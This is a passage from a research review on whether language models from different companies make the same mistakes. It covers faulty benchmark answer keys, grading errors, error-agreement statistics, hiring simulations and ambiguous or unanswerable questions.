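Nananukul and Kejriwal gave 3,076 medical exam and research questions to twelve models from six providers, and all twelve missed 107 of them (3.5%). On 94 of the 107, at least eight models chose the same wrong answer. If the models had spread their wrong answers evenly over the options, that would have happened on about 20.

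Some of the 107 questions are visibly defective, such as a dental question with garbled options. On others, the models' answer looks at least as good as the official one. For example, one question asks whether the Barthel index, a disability scale, is by itself an adequate measure of outcome after a stroke. The official answer is "yes", but all twelve models answered "no".

Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model that was not among the twelve, judged the answer key to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107 questions (61%). It made the same judgment for only 13% of the 445 questions on which the four best models disagreed. Faulty keys thus seem to be concentrated among the questions that every model fails. But no clinician checked these judgments, and if Claude Opus 5.5 makes the same error as the other models on a question, it will judge a correct key to be faulty. Nananukul and Kejriwal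 describe the 107 as questions that need review.

When models agree on an answer that differs from the official one, that is only a weak sign that the answer key is wrong. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) describes a hand check of three suspect questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Only one had independent evidence that its key was wrong. Another was ambiguous, and the third listed the same wrong option twice.

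### When experts re-mark the answers

Physicists did the checking for Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*. They reviewed every answer by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol that the original graders of four physics tests had rejected:

| Test | Questions | Rejected | Faulty question or key | Grader error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
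| PHYBench | 100 | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 502 | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

Fewer than 5% of the rejected answers were the model's fault. One faulty question asks for an electron's time of flight and lists three options, but gives no distance or speed. The model replied that the answer could not be determined and was marked wrong.

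The procedure may have favoured the model somewhat. The reviewers, who were doctoral students, saw its answer and an AI-written preliminary review before they decided. Two reviewers judged 196 of the 250 cases and agreed on 71% of them, and a third settled the rest. Most of their disagreements were about whether the question or the grader was at fault, and only 22 were about whether the model was. Even if the model had been at fault in all 22, the test or its grader would still account for most of the rejections.

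These questions were in the audit because one model had failed them, so the table does not measure shared failure, but other models' scores provide some evidence of it. On HLE-Physics, part of a large expert-written test called Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 47.0% on all 202 questions and 75.7% on the 116 left after 86 faulty ones were removed. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 41.0% to 64.9%. If both models did about as well on the 116 questions in each round, they had scored only 8% or 9% on the faulty 86. If so, more than two-fifths of the test consisted of faulty questions on which models from three providers were nearly always marked wrong.

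For two further tests, the physicists checked every question in a sample chosen without regard to whether models had failed it, which gives better estimates of how common faults are. They found defects in 30 of 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark and 21 of 56 in CritPt. Many of the defects were missing assumptions. For example, one question about a magnetic material left open which of two common conventions applied, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four. The physicists could repair most such questions by adding a sentence.

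### Faults in tests of social reasoning

Questions about people have similar problems. For *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?* (Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues, 2025), two researchers examined every item in three tests. One of the tests, SocialIQa, covers motives and reactions in everyday situations. They found faults in 576 of its 1,954 items (29.5%), most often a vague or inconsistent question that allowed more than one answer.

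ToMi consists of generated stories in which people move objects, with questions about where someone believes an object is. In 50 of 600 questions, the official answer contradicted the story. The scoring was also too strict, since about 30% of the replies marked wrong were true but less specific than the official answer, such as the room where an object was instead of the box that held it. FauxPas-EAI, which tests whether a model recognises a social blunder, had faults in 4 of its 44 stories.

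When Mousavi and colleagues removed the faulty SocialIQa items, OpenAI's o1 rose from 80% to 92% and GPT-3 from 56% to 63%. These figures imply that faulty items accounted for about seven in ten of o1's errors and four in ten of GPT-3's, which fits the expectation that a test's faults cause a larger share of a better model's errors. All five models they tested are now old, but the fault rates don't depend on the models and still apply to anyone who uses those tests.

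Cleaning made almost no difference to scores on FauxPas-EAI. GPT-4's accuracy on single questions rose from 82% to 84%, and the share of stories for which it got all four questions right rose from 39% to 40%. Faulty questions are therefore a poor explanation for failures on that test, although we can't tell from averages whether the models fail on the same stories.

### Grading programs

Grading mistakes increase the overlap between models' failures if they depend on the question. One PHYBench problem asks for the tension in a rope around three balls of weight P. GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), which equals the reference answer, √6P/18. The grading program compared the form of the two expressions and gave no credit. Any model that writes the result the same way will be marked wrong on the same question. PHYBench's grader made 40 such mistakes in the 56 answers it rejected.

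Grading mistakes that depend on a model's writing style make a wordy model look less like the others than it is, because it is wrongly marked as failing questions that they pass. They can also make two wordy models look more alike than they are. Chen's first grading program misread wordy replies because it took the first letter it found as the chosen option. It mis-scored Llama-4-Maverick by 0.26, compared with an average error of 0.05 across the pool. Chen regraded all the stored replies before calculating any overlap.

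Even if answers are graded correctly against the key, the key itself may be wrong. All 67 of Chen's models failed the same 17 mathematics problems, more than twice as many as the correlations between pairs of models predict. Even a statistical model that allowed for stronger clustering of failures predicted only half as many. Chen concludes that all the models fail a certain share of problems, however correlated their failures are on the rest. About ten wrong answers in the key would account for the excess, but so would about ten problems that are too hard for every model. A mathematician could find out which explanation is right by working through the 17 problems.

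The answer key may contain errors even if no question is missed by every model (an all-wrong rate of zero). In a large group answering multiple-choice questions, some weak model will probably pick by luck the answer that the key wrongly marks as correct. This may partly explain why, when Chen tested 52 models on the multiple-choice version of GPQA-Diamond, no question was missed by all of them.

### Telling the explanations apart

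Difficulty and wrong answer keys do not explain all the shared failures. Most models failed Wunderlich's car-wash question, although most people got it right and nobody disputes the key. Calling the question hard for language models only restates the result. Difficulty also does not explain why the models on the Hugging Face leaderboard cluster by family. Wrong keys leave 42 of the 107 medical questions unexplained, even if Claude Opus 5.5 was right about the other 65.

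A hard question, a wrong key and a flaw that models share should leave different traces:

| | Hard question | Wrong key | Shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger models | do better than weaker ones | do no better, or worse | may do no better |
| Models' wrong answers | scatter, unless one option is tempting | agree, and are in fact right | often agree, and are wrong |
| Experts who solve it afresh | struggle, but uphold the key | reject the key | uphold the key, often with ease |

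The first row follows because, when the answer key is wrong, a strong model gives the true answer and loses the point, while a weak one sometimes picks the official answer by accident. In item response theory, such a question has negative discrimination, so fitting an item response model to existing results can produce a list of questions whose keys may be wrong.

To go further, researchers need each model's actual answers, preferably from several runs, and an estimate of each question's difficulty that does not come from the models under comparison. They could base that estimate on people's error rates or on results from other providers' models, though those models may have the same flaw. They also need experts to check the answer keys without knowing how the models did. For CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, Ansari and colleagues asked reviewers to sketch their own approach before reading the reference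 solution.

Reviewers should also check questions that models got right. Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026), in *BioEVAL*, mixed the 20 bioengineering questions that models failed most often with the 20 they answered best, and had experts review all 40 without knowing which were which. The experts flagged 21, so at least one flagged question was among the 20 answered best. If an answer key contains the same mistake that the models make, their shared failure is scored as a shared success, and a check limited to failed questions will miss it.

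## How often do models from different companies make the same mistakes?

When two models both get a four-option knowledge question wrong, they choose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they chose among the wrong options at random. Kim and colleagues found this by analysing the answers of 71 models from 15 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, to the 14,042 MMLU questions on the HELM leaderboard. They repeated the analysis with 349 models and 12,032 questions from the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options. There, models that were both wrong chose the same option 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% for random wrong answers. All pairs of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed on wrong answers more often than chance.

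HELM is better than the Hugging Face leaderboard for comparing mistakes across companies, because many of the Hugging Face models are modified copies. Someone takes a published model such as Qwen2.5-14B, trains it further and uploads the result under a new name. Kim and colleagues included at most five models from each such contributor, but models from two contributors can still descend from the same original. The newest models on both leaderboards date from around the end of 2024.

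A tempting wrong option is enough to produce an error agreement of 60%, even if the models don't copy one another. Suppose each question has one such option, and a model that fails picks it 75% of the time and each of the other two wrong options 12.5% of the time. Two models that do this independently will match on 0.75² + 2 × 0.125², or 59%, of the questions both get wrong. The figure therefore shows how strongly models favor the same wrong option, but not how much of that preference is due to the question itself, which is again the objection from item difficulty.

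The random rate is also a little too low as a baseline, because models that are guessing may favour certain letters. For this reason, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) replaces the flat one-in-three rate with a baseline that shuffles each model's wrong answers, which preserves its letter preferences. Against that baseline, a comparison of GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 science questions had too few shared errors for a firm result. Letter preferences probably matter little for large models. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found such a preference across 24 models, but the result depended on one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B.

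Some pairs of models are also near-duplicates, which the averages don't show. Two of Meta's Llama models had an error agreement of 97% on HELM, as expected given that one is based on the other. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 reached 99.87%. Both were wrong on about 22% of the questions, or roughly 3,100, and their answers differed on only about four of these, so a user would have gained almost nothing by asking one for a second opinion on the other's answers. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the two models.

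### What makes two models more alike

Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each feature of a pair of models adds to their error agreement when the other features stay the same. Coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face but only 2.2 on HELM. Sharing an architecture, the basic design of the network, added 7.6 points on Hugging Face. HELM has no comparable architecture data because many of its models are proprietary.

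Accuracy enters the regression in standard deviations from the average, along with a term for the two models' accuracies multiplied together. The coefficients are easier to read as predicted error agreement for particular pairs:

| Pair of models | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Different companies, both of average accuracy | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Different companies, both one standard deviation above average | 0.45 | 0.74 |
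| Different companies, both one standard deviation below average | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Different companies, one above and one below | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Same company, both of average accuracy | 0.46 | 0.62 |

The Hugging Face column assumes different architectures and otherwise average features. On HELM, accuracy affects how often models agree on their errors much more than company does. Two accurate models from different companies agree on their errors more often than two average models from the same company. On Hugging Face, accuracy has a weaker effect, and two poor models agree on their errors slightly more often than a good model and a poor one do.

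The recorded features explain 61% of the variation between pairs on HELM and 34% on Hugging Face, so a pair's error agreement can be well above or below the level predicted from its companies and accuracies. The published standard errors are tiny, but they understate the uncertainty because they appear to be calculated as if the 60,726 Hugging Face pairs were independent, even though each model belongs to 348 of them. Tieman and Markou avoid this problem by resampling whole models instead of pairs.

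Tieman and Markou also found that the similarity of two models' writing predicts some of the remaining variation. They collected replies from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and ran pairs of replies through a compression program. Two replies that compress much better together than separately share patterns of text. They then removed the similarity due to reply length and character frequency. Pairs of models whose replies differed more after this adjustment shared fewer wrong answers on all ten tests, with accuracy and similarity of meaning held constant. The average partial correlation between this difference and shared errors was a modest −0.22, so the method can help to choose between candidate models but cannot replace a direct comparison of their errors.

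Choosing models from different families may reduce shared mistakes less than the lower correlation between their errors suggests. Gorbett and colleagues examined 15 downloadable models from five families, using simple classifiers that read a true-or-false verdict from each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, the correlation between errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. Yet the share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share was higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%).

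How often two models fail together depends on each model's own error rate as well as the correlation between their errors. If both models wrongly accept 20% of false claims, they fail together on 9.8% of them at the same-family correlation of 0.36 and on 8.2% at the different-family correlation of 0.26, so changing family removes only about a sixth of the joint failures. Joint failure rates for individual pairs in the study ranged from 0.5% to 29%. Models' written answers may behave differently from verdicts read from their internal activity, but test results for a particular pair are a better guide than family names.

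### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

The accuracy effect in the HELM data fits a trend that Goel and colleagues reported in 2025. They compared 130 models that developers had officially released on the Hugging Face leaderboard, leaving out the many amateur modifications. The comparison used 11,828 questions from MMLU-Pro and 23 multiple-choice tasks from Big-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and calculated each model's average CAPA, a chance-adjusted measure of agreement, with models in the same group from other developers. CAPA rose with accuracy on both tests.

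The trend appeared in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro and in most of the Big-Bench Hard tasks, where the estimates are noisier because each task has at most 250 questions. Error consistency and a version of CAPA that ignores probabilities also showed the trend. A measure of the distance between the models' probability distributions showed no clear trend, but this is weak evidence against the trend because the measure does not correct for accuracy.

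Instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow users' requests, showed a steeper trend than base models, which lack that training. For example, CAPA between Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B was 0.04 for the base versions and 0.17 for the instruction-tuned ones. The higher values are more relevant because most people use instruction-tuned models.

The choice of measure matters more in Kim and colleagues' regressions. In an appendix, they replaced error agreement with correlated wrong-answer agreement, which also counts questions that only one of the two models gets wrong. On HELM, this agreement still rises with accuracy, from 0.23 for two models one standard deviation below average to 0.32 for two models one standard deviation above. On Hugging Face, it is 0.26 for both kinds of pair and 0.22 for a good model paired with a poor one.

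Among questions that at least one of two models got wrong, pairs of good models from the Hugging Face leaderboard gave the same wrong answer about as often as pairs of poor ones. This is compatible with shared errors exceeding chance by a growing margin as models improve, because accurate models with independent errors would seldom fail together. Better models also get fewer questions wrong, so the total number of shared mistakes can fall even while the remaining mistakes become more alike.

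Goel and colleagues compared stronger and weaker models on the same leaderboard, so their result describes differences in ability rather than change over time. Extending it to later models requires assuming that they follow the same pattern.

### Evidence from newer models

Studies from 2026 still find that models from different companies make the same mistakes, but they test only indirectly whether this overlap has grown since 2024. *The Future of Facts* (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.4 verify factual statements. On all three datasets, the two models agreed on wrong verdicts more often than chance would predict, but one pair of models is too few to establish a trend.

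*Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) provides a more direct comparison of older and newer models from the same providers. It used OpenAI and Google models to rate company calls, then repeated the ratings with their September 2026 successors. Agreement between the two providers' models rose from 0.68 to 0.73 on how clearly managers spoke, and from 0.37 to 0.61 on how specific the statements were. On specificity, both providers' models also moved closer to a traditional benchmark, OpenAI's from 0.52 to 0.57 and Google's from 0.44 to 0.65. Greater accuracy alone raises agreement, so at least part of the convergence on specificity may be due to improvement. On clarity, the models converged without both moving closer to the benchmark, which is harder to explain by improved accuracy.

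Research on open-ended writing suggests that different models are becoming less alike in some ways. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tracked five model families from 2024 to 2026 on 25 measures of text. The distance between different models changed significantly on 21 measures and grew on 14 of those. The models diverged mainly in wording, layout and how they opened and closed replies, while the overall meaning of their replies grew more similar.

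This divergence is poor evidence against a trend towards similar mistakes, because two models can give the same wrong advice in different words or formats. When Tieman and Markou held accuracy constant, even the distance in meaning between two models' open-ended replies had almost no relationship with how often they shared wrong answers on tests (a partial correlation of −0.02). The trend that Goel and colleagues found is therefore plausible for current models, but repeating their analysis on models from 2026 would give much better evidence than any of these studies.

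### Rating CVs and forecasting events

Kim and colleagues' third dataset comes closer to testing judgement than knowledge questions do. Twenty models from Meta, Mistral, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI rated how well each of 60 CVs fitted each of 30 job descriptions, for a total of 1,800 pairs. The CVs and jobs came in equal parts from general IT, web development, and consulting and finance. The models scored each pair from 1 to 10 and were instructed to consider relevant experience, skills and the candidate's potential to grow.

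The researchers rated 450 of the pairs themselves by the same criteria. The errors of two models from different companies (each model's rating minus the human one) typically had a correlation of about 0.65. The correlation was only 0.02 higher for models from the same company, and the difference was not statistically significant.

This correlation overstates how alike the models' own mistakes are, because the calculation subtracts the same human score from both ratings. If the human underrates a candidate by two points, both models appear to overrate that candidate by two. Suppose the models' own errors are independent, each with variance σ², and the human's errors have variance τ². The correlation between the measured errors is then:

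correlation = τ² / (σ² + τ²)

When σ² and τ² are equal, the result is 0.5 even though the models have no mistakes in common. For the result to reach 0.65 this way, the variance of the human errors would have to be nearly twice that of each model's errors.

Comparing the models' ratings directly avoids the subtraction. Ratings from two models of different companies typically had a correlation of about 0.64, while the models' correlations with the human ratings averaged 0.58. If the human ratings were exactly right and the models erred independently, the correlation between two models should be only about 0.58 × 0.58, or 0.34. Noise in the human ratings could explain the difference, but only if it made up nearly half of their variation. That is possible for a task this subjective, and a second set of human ratings would help to check. For now, it seems more likely that the models share some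 standards that the human raters didn't use.

Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which every firm advertised the same job, ranked the applicants with a language model, and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, an applicant would miss every interview with probability 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. When the firms drew their models at random from the 20 available, about 20% of applicants got no interview, roughly the share that five or six firms ranking at random would exclude. The share is this high because the models' rankings overlap, so an applicant ranked low by one model is likely to be ranked low by the others. If every firm used the same model, 75% would get no interview.

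The simulation compares rankings with one another, not with the human ratings, so it does not show that those 20% were wrongly rejected. Two-thirds of the CVs came from outside the advertised job's field, and many of those applicants may have been unsuitable. The result shows that applicants get fewer separate chances than the number of firms suggests, whether or not the rejections were correct.

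In a second simulation, each firm could hire one person, and applicants with several offers chose among them. Here the effects of similarity were mixed:

- **Firms:** They were least likely to hire the applicants with the highest human ratings when they all used one model. They did best with the latest model from each of five companies, even though these were more correlated than models drawn at random. The gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.
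- **Applicants who got a job:** They were more likely to get one they preferred when all firms used the same model, because the successful ones had more offers to choose from.
- **Applicants who applied widely:** Applying to 30 firms instead of one made a job about seven times as likely if the firms ranked at random, but only about twice as likely if they all used the same model.

Forecasting shows a similar overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the predictions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about events. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, and it was 0.78 on the 414 questions with no sign that the models had already seen the outcome. The paper's comparison figures for human forecasters, 0.1 to 0.3, come from earlier research on other questions. Some overlap is unavoidable because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the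 same direction, so a fair comparison would need people and models to forecast the same events.

### What multiple-choice tests leave out

On a multiple-choice question, a model usually can't point out that the question is badly posed, ask for a missing fact or give a qualified answer, and these may be the best responses to an ambiguous request. Two models that would handle such a request very differently can therefore give the same answer when they have to pick from a list of options.

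The person who writes a multiple-choice test also writes the wrong answers. Two models that misunderstand a question in different ways may choose the same option because it is the closest to the different answers they would have given in free text. The options can also prevent a shared mistake. If both models would have given a wrong answer that isn't listed, its absence is a clue that it is wrong. Error agreement on multiple-choice questions could therefore be higher or lower than in ordinary use.

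The scoring also does not distinguish a near miss from a serious error, a limitation that Kim and colleagues acknowledge. That difference is often what matters in judgement tasks. The scoring treats two models that both rate a good candidate one point too low the same as two that both reject the candidate, which is a more harmful mistake.

MMLU tests knowledge, and a model can know the law of negligence but still misread why a neighbour is upset. Two models that confuse the same legal terms may also disagree about whether a friend deserves an apology. The 60% figure is good evidence that models from different companies share many wrong beliefs, but we would need to test them on ambiguous requests and moral dilemmas to know whether they make the same mistakes there.

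## Do models fail together on ambiguous questions?

Models are more likely to fail as a group on ambiguous items than on clear ones. But their errors are almost as strongly correlated on clear items, so ambiguity is probably not the main reason the errors coincide. The best evidence for both points comes from Kohli, who compared the answers of nine judge models from seven families with those of 100 people on every item.

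### Nine models and 100 people

The human answers come from ChaosNLI, for which Nie, Zhou and Bansal gathered 100 new labels for each of 4,645 items from three older tests (*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions*, 2020). Two of the tests, MNLI and SNLI, cover natural language inference, in which labellers judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From these two, Nie and colleagues took only items on which just three of the original five labellers had agreed. In the third test, AlphaNLI, labellers read the beginning and end of a story and choose which of two events better explains what happened in between.

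Some disagreements persisted with 100 labellers. For one item, they read about a person gliding at sunrise under a huge parachute and judged whether the person is falling to safety. Fifty said this follows from the description, and fifty said the description neither implies this nor rules it out. Other disagreements mostly disappeared. Three of the five original labellers thought a woman wearing headphones on a bench must be listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new ones said she might or might not be. On MNLI, the new majority label differed from the old one on 32% of the items.

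Kohli divided each test's items into thirds by how much people agreed on them, then sampled equally from each third, for 1,000 items per test. The correct answer to each item was the label the majority of people chose. The panel had two models each from OpenAI and Meta and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. Most, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, now have stronger successors.

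| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of votes, nine models | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Average φ between two models | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Average φ between two people | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Accuracy of the nine models' majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single model | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |

The effective number of votes adjusts a panel's size for the correlation φ between its members' errors. The figures for people follow from Kohli's estimate that ten people would count as 5.79, 4.78 and 4.03 effective votes on the three tests. Kohli drew these ten labels at random from the 100 for each item, which removes the effect of any habits a labeller carries from one item to the next. The errors of a real panel of ten people might therefore be more correlated than the table shows, though probably not as correlated as the models' errors.

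On MNLI, all nine models were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. They all gave the same answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong. Independent models with the same accuracy would be wrong on about 0.02% of the items they all agreed on.

Kohli also found that the models lean towards "contradicts". They gave this answer on 26 of the 51 items that all nine failed, although people chose it on only 16.5% of the whole sample. This comparison exaggerates the leaning, because "contradicts" is always one of the two possible wrong answers when people chose "follows" or "neither". Among the 51 items, the models split almost evenly where people chose "follows", answering "contradicts" on 12 and "neither" on 11. They favoured "contradicts" only where people chose "neither", giving that answer 14 times and "follows" at most 7 times. The models therefore share a tendency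 to treat a statement that the text leaves open as one that the text rules out.

The wording may explain part of this. Kohli asked the models to choose between "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction", while Nie and colleagues had asked people whether the statement was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. A reader can see a conflict between two sentences without being certain that one of them is false. Kohli also tried a reworded prompt, and φ stayed at 0.39, but we can't tell from that whether the leaning towards "contradicts" changed.

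Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. On MNLI, φ rose to 0.46, the effective number of votes fell to 1.94, and the majority's accuracy fell to 69.2%. Changing the order of the labels or adding randomness to the answers had almost no effect. Kohli concludes that shared reasoning amplifies shared errors. Another possible explanation is that the human labels record quick readings, since the median time per MNLI item was 13 seconds. A model that thinks for longer may reach a stricter reading than most people did. If several models do this, they will move away from the answer key together without reasoning any worse. Labels from people who had time to reflect would help decide between these explanations.

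### Is ambiguity the cause?

Models fail together much more often on ambiguous questions. Of the 51 MNLI items that every model got wrong, 36 were in the third of items on which people disagreed most and 5 were in the third on which they agreed most. The all-wrong rate β was therefore about 11% for the most disputed third and 1.5% for the least disputed.

Ambiguity has much less effect on the correlation between errors. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes, which corresponds to a φ of about 0.30. That sample is small, and Kohli gives no confidence interval for it. But the models were equivalent to even fewer votes, 1.99, on RewardBench, where they choose the better of two replies and are scored against a fixed answer key. Their majority was right on 93% of those items. The correlation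 should have been much weaker in both cases if ambiguity were its main cause.

Kohli also simulated how well the panel would have done if its members had erred independently. The simulation drew each model's votes at random, based on how often that model gave each answer at each of three levels of human disagreement. The simulated majority was right on about 94% of MNLI items, 22 percentage points more than the real one. Allowing for human disagreement explained only 6.8% of this gap. With ten levels instead of three, it explained 13.5% on MNLI and at most about a third on any of the tests.

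Kohli also shuffled each model's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement. This preserves any correlation that arises because people find some items harder than others, and removes the rest. The average φ fell from 0.39 to 0.06.

These results seem to conflict with those of Jo and colleagues, who found that item difficulty accounts for much of the overlap between models on knowledge tests. But Kohli counts an item as difficult if people disagree about it, whereas Jo and colleagues estimate difficulty from the models' failures.

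Suppose 95 of 100 people answer "neither" and all nine models answer "contradicts". The item is easy by Kohli's definition, so difficulty can't explain why the models failed together. Jo and colleagues define an item that every model fails as extremely difficult, so by their definition difficulty fully explains the same failure.

Both findings can therefore be true if models struggle with the same items as one another, but often not with the items people disagree on. Kohli's data fit this explanation, since the rank correlation across items between disagreement among people and disagreement among models was only 0.30. Neither analysis shows why the models struggle with those items. An item may require a skill that people have and models lack, or the models may have learned the same misreading from similar training data.

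### When the majority is not the truth

The main objection to Kohli's results, which Kohli acknowledges, is that the most popular label isn't necessarily the right one. On 22 of the 51 items that all the models got wrong, no label got even half of the human votes. On average, 35% of people had chosen the answer that counted as the models' error, so a model that gave that answer may not have misread the item.

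Nie and colleagues had a different group of people label 200 items from each test, again with 100 labels per item. The new majority matched the earlier one on 97% of AlphaNLI items and 94% of SNLI items, but on only 86% of MNLI items. By Kohli's scoring rule, a second crowd of 100 people would be wrong on about 14% of MNLI items, half the error rate of the nine models' majority. Models that give the second crowd's answer on such items will be marked wrong together, just as they would be if the answer key contained a mistake.

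The objection is therefore serious for MNLI but much weaker for AlphaNLI, where a second crowd would be wrong on only 3% of items and the models' majority was wrong on 11%. The models' errors on AlphaNLI still had a correlation of 0.33. Exact ties in the human vote matter very little, because when Kohli switched the official answer on all 28 tied items, the effective number of votes changed by at most 1.3%. But that check does not cover near-ties, such as 52 votes to 48, which a second crowd could also reverse.

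Models also share errors when the official answer is a quantity instead of a vote. An audit in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, the study of rough numerical estimates, flagged 5.5% of the official answers as suspect. Removing those answers changed the models' average error per item by only 5.3%.

Nie and colleagues recommend comparing a model's answers with the whole distribution of human answers. Kohli did this for the panel using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the share of people and the share of models giving each answer. If people split evenly between "follows" and "neither" while all nine models answer "follows", the distance is (0.5 + 0.5)/2, or 0.5. On MNLI, the average distance was 0.19 for the third of items on which people agreed most, 0.26 for the middle third and 0.35 for the most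 disputed third.

Part of this distance is unavoidable, because nine votes can't reproduce the shares of 100 people exactly. Nine people drawn at random would differ from the full crowd by about 0.08 on average if the crowd split 90 to 10, by 0.14 if it split evenly between two labels, and by 0.18 if it split evenly among three. The distances for the models are clearly larger than these, so the models concentrate on one reading more than people do.

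The two ways of scoring reward opposite behaviour. Suppose 56 of 100 people choose one answer and 44 choose another. A model that always gives the more popular answer is never wrong under majority scoring, but it never gives the answer that 44 people chose. A model that gives the two answers in the same proportions as people do is wrong 44% of the time under majority scoring. Nie and colleagues saw some of this divergence in language models from 2020, which were much smaller than today's and were trained specifically for these tests. DistilBERT was the least accurate of them on SNLI and MNLI, but by one measure its probabilities were the closest to the human distribution.

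If answers are compared as distributions, two models fail together when both give little probability to an answer that many people give. Kohli's comparison pools the nine votes, so it can't show which models underweight the same readings. Measuring that would require each model's probabilities or many repeated answers from each model.

### Unclear and unanswerable requests

Outside a test, a model can respond to an unclear question by asking for the missing information or declining to answer. For example, someone may ask how much of a drug to give a dog that has been prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without mentioning the dog's weight. This example comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. The questions come from 20 data sets and cover missing context, unclear intent, false premises,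 outdated information, matters of opinion and facts that nobody knows.

Models abstained almost perfectly on one set of unknowable facts and almost never on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. Models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than versions without it, and often gave a definite answer even when their written reasoning contained doubts.

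These results show categories in which many models are weak, but they don't show which individual questions the models fail in common. No model ranked first on every data set, so the models probably fail on some different questions.

Models often seem to detect that a question is ambiguous or unsolvable but answer it anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but don't act on this information. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) describes the same pattern for ambiguous questions, where models recognise the ambiguity but rarely ask for clarification. These findings suggest that models share a tendency to answer more than an inability to detect missing information.

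How often models ask for clarification varies widely between providers. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each worked through 100 sessions of underspecified office tasks and could ask the user questions at any time. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of the sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. If the three models had the same tasks, all of them failed to ask in between 25% and 48% of the sessions. However, *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites a test in which all ten models asked too little, and the problem grew worse as conversations went on.

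*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 48 computer tasks, such as setting permissions on a directory. Each task had one complete version and six in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. GLM-5.3, two OpenAI models and two DeepSeek models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and manage its work. An attempt succeeded only if the model finished the task without breaking any of its rules.

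The success rate was 76.5% when the information was complete, 12.5% when the goal was missing and zero when the constraints were missing. An average rarely shows whether models fail on the same tasks, but this zero does, because every model failed all 48 tasks in every harness (β was 100%). The result is weak evidence about the models' judgement, though, because they finished 77.5% of those tasks and were then marked as failing for breaking a rule that the instructions had left out. They could have avoided this only by asking the user or being unusually cautious.

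The figure for missing goals also makes the models look worse than it should, because nobody answered their questions and an agent that rightly stopped to ask counted as having failed. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers to the agents' questions would have raised success from 12.5% to 36.6% for missing goals, but only from 0% to 3.2% for missing constraints, which the agents seldom asked about.

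How often an agent asked for clarification depended more on the harness, the software around the model, than on the model itself. When information was incomplete, agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. Some of the apparent shared failure to ask may therefore come from the harness, and changing the model alone won't remove that part.

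### Impossible premises and conflicting instructions

In a stress test on arithmetic, all four models did badly when problems included conflicting instructions or rested on an impossible premise. The stronger models handled paraphrases, typing errors and layout changes well. For the test, described in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) altered 100 grade-school problems in seven ways to produce 4,473 variants. The models, all now old, were OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Microsoft's small phi4-mini.

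Impossible premises were one of five ways in which Golsefid made problems unanswerable. A model earned credit for refusing to answer or pointing out the flaw:

| Why the question has no answer | Credit earned, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Essential information is missing | 92–95% |
| It cites invented evidence | 78–90% |
| Nobody can know the value yet | 36–74% |
| It concerns an invented entity | 33–67% |
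| Its premise is impossible | 7–47% |

On questions with impossible premises, the three models from OpenAI and Google earned only 7% or 8% of the credit. They did the arithmetic and returned a number. Phi4-mini, the weakest of the four on ordinary problems, earned 47%. After allowing for partial credit, each of the other three can have flagged at most about 11% of the questions. Even if they each flagged different questions, all three failed together on at least two-thirds of them.

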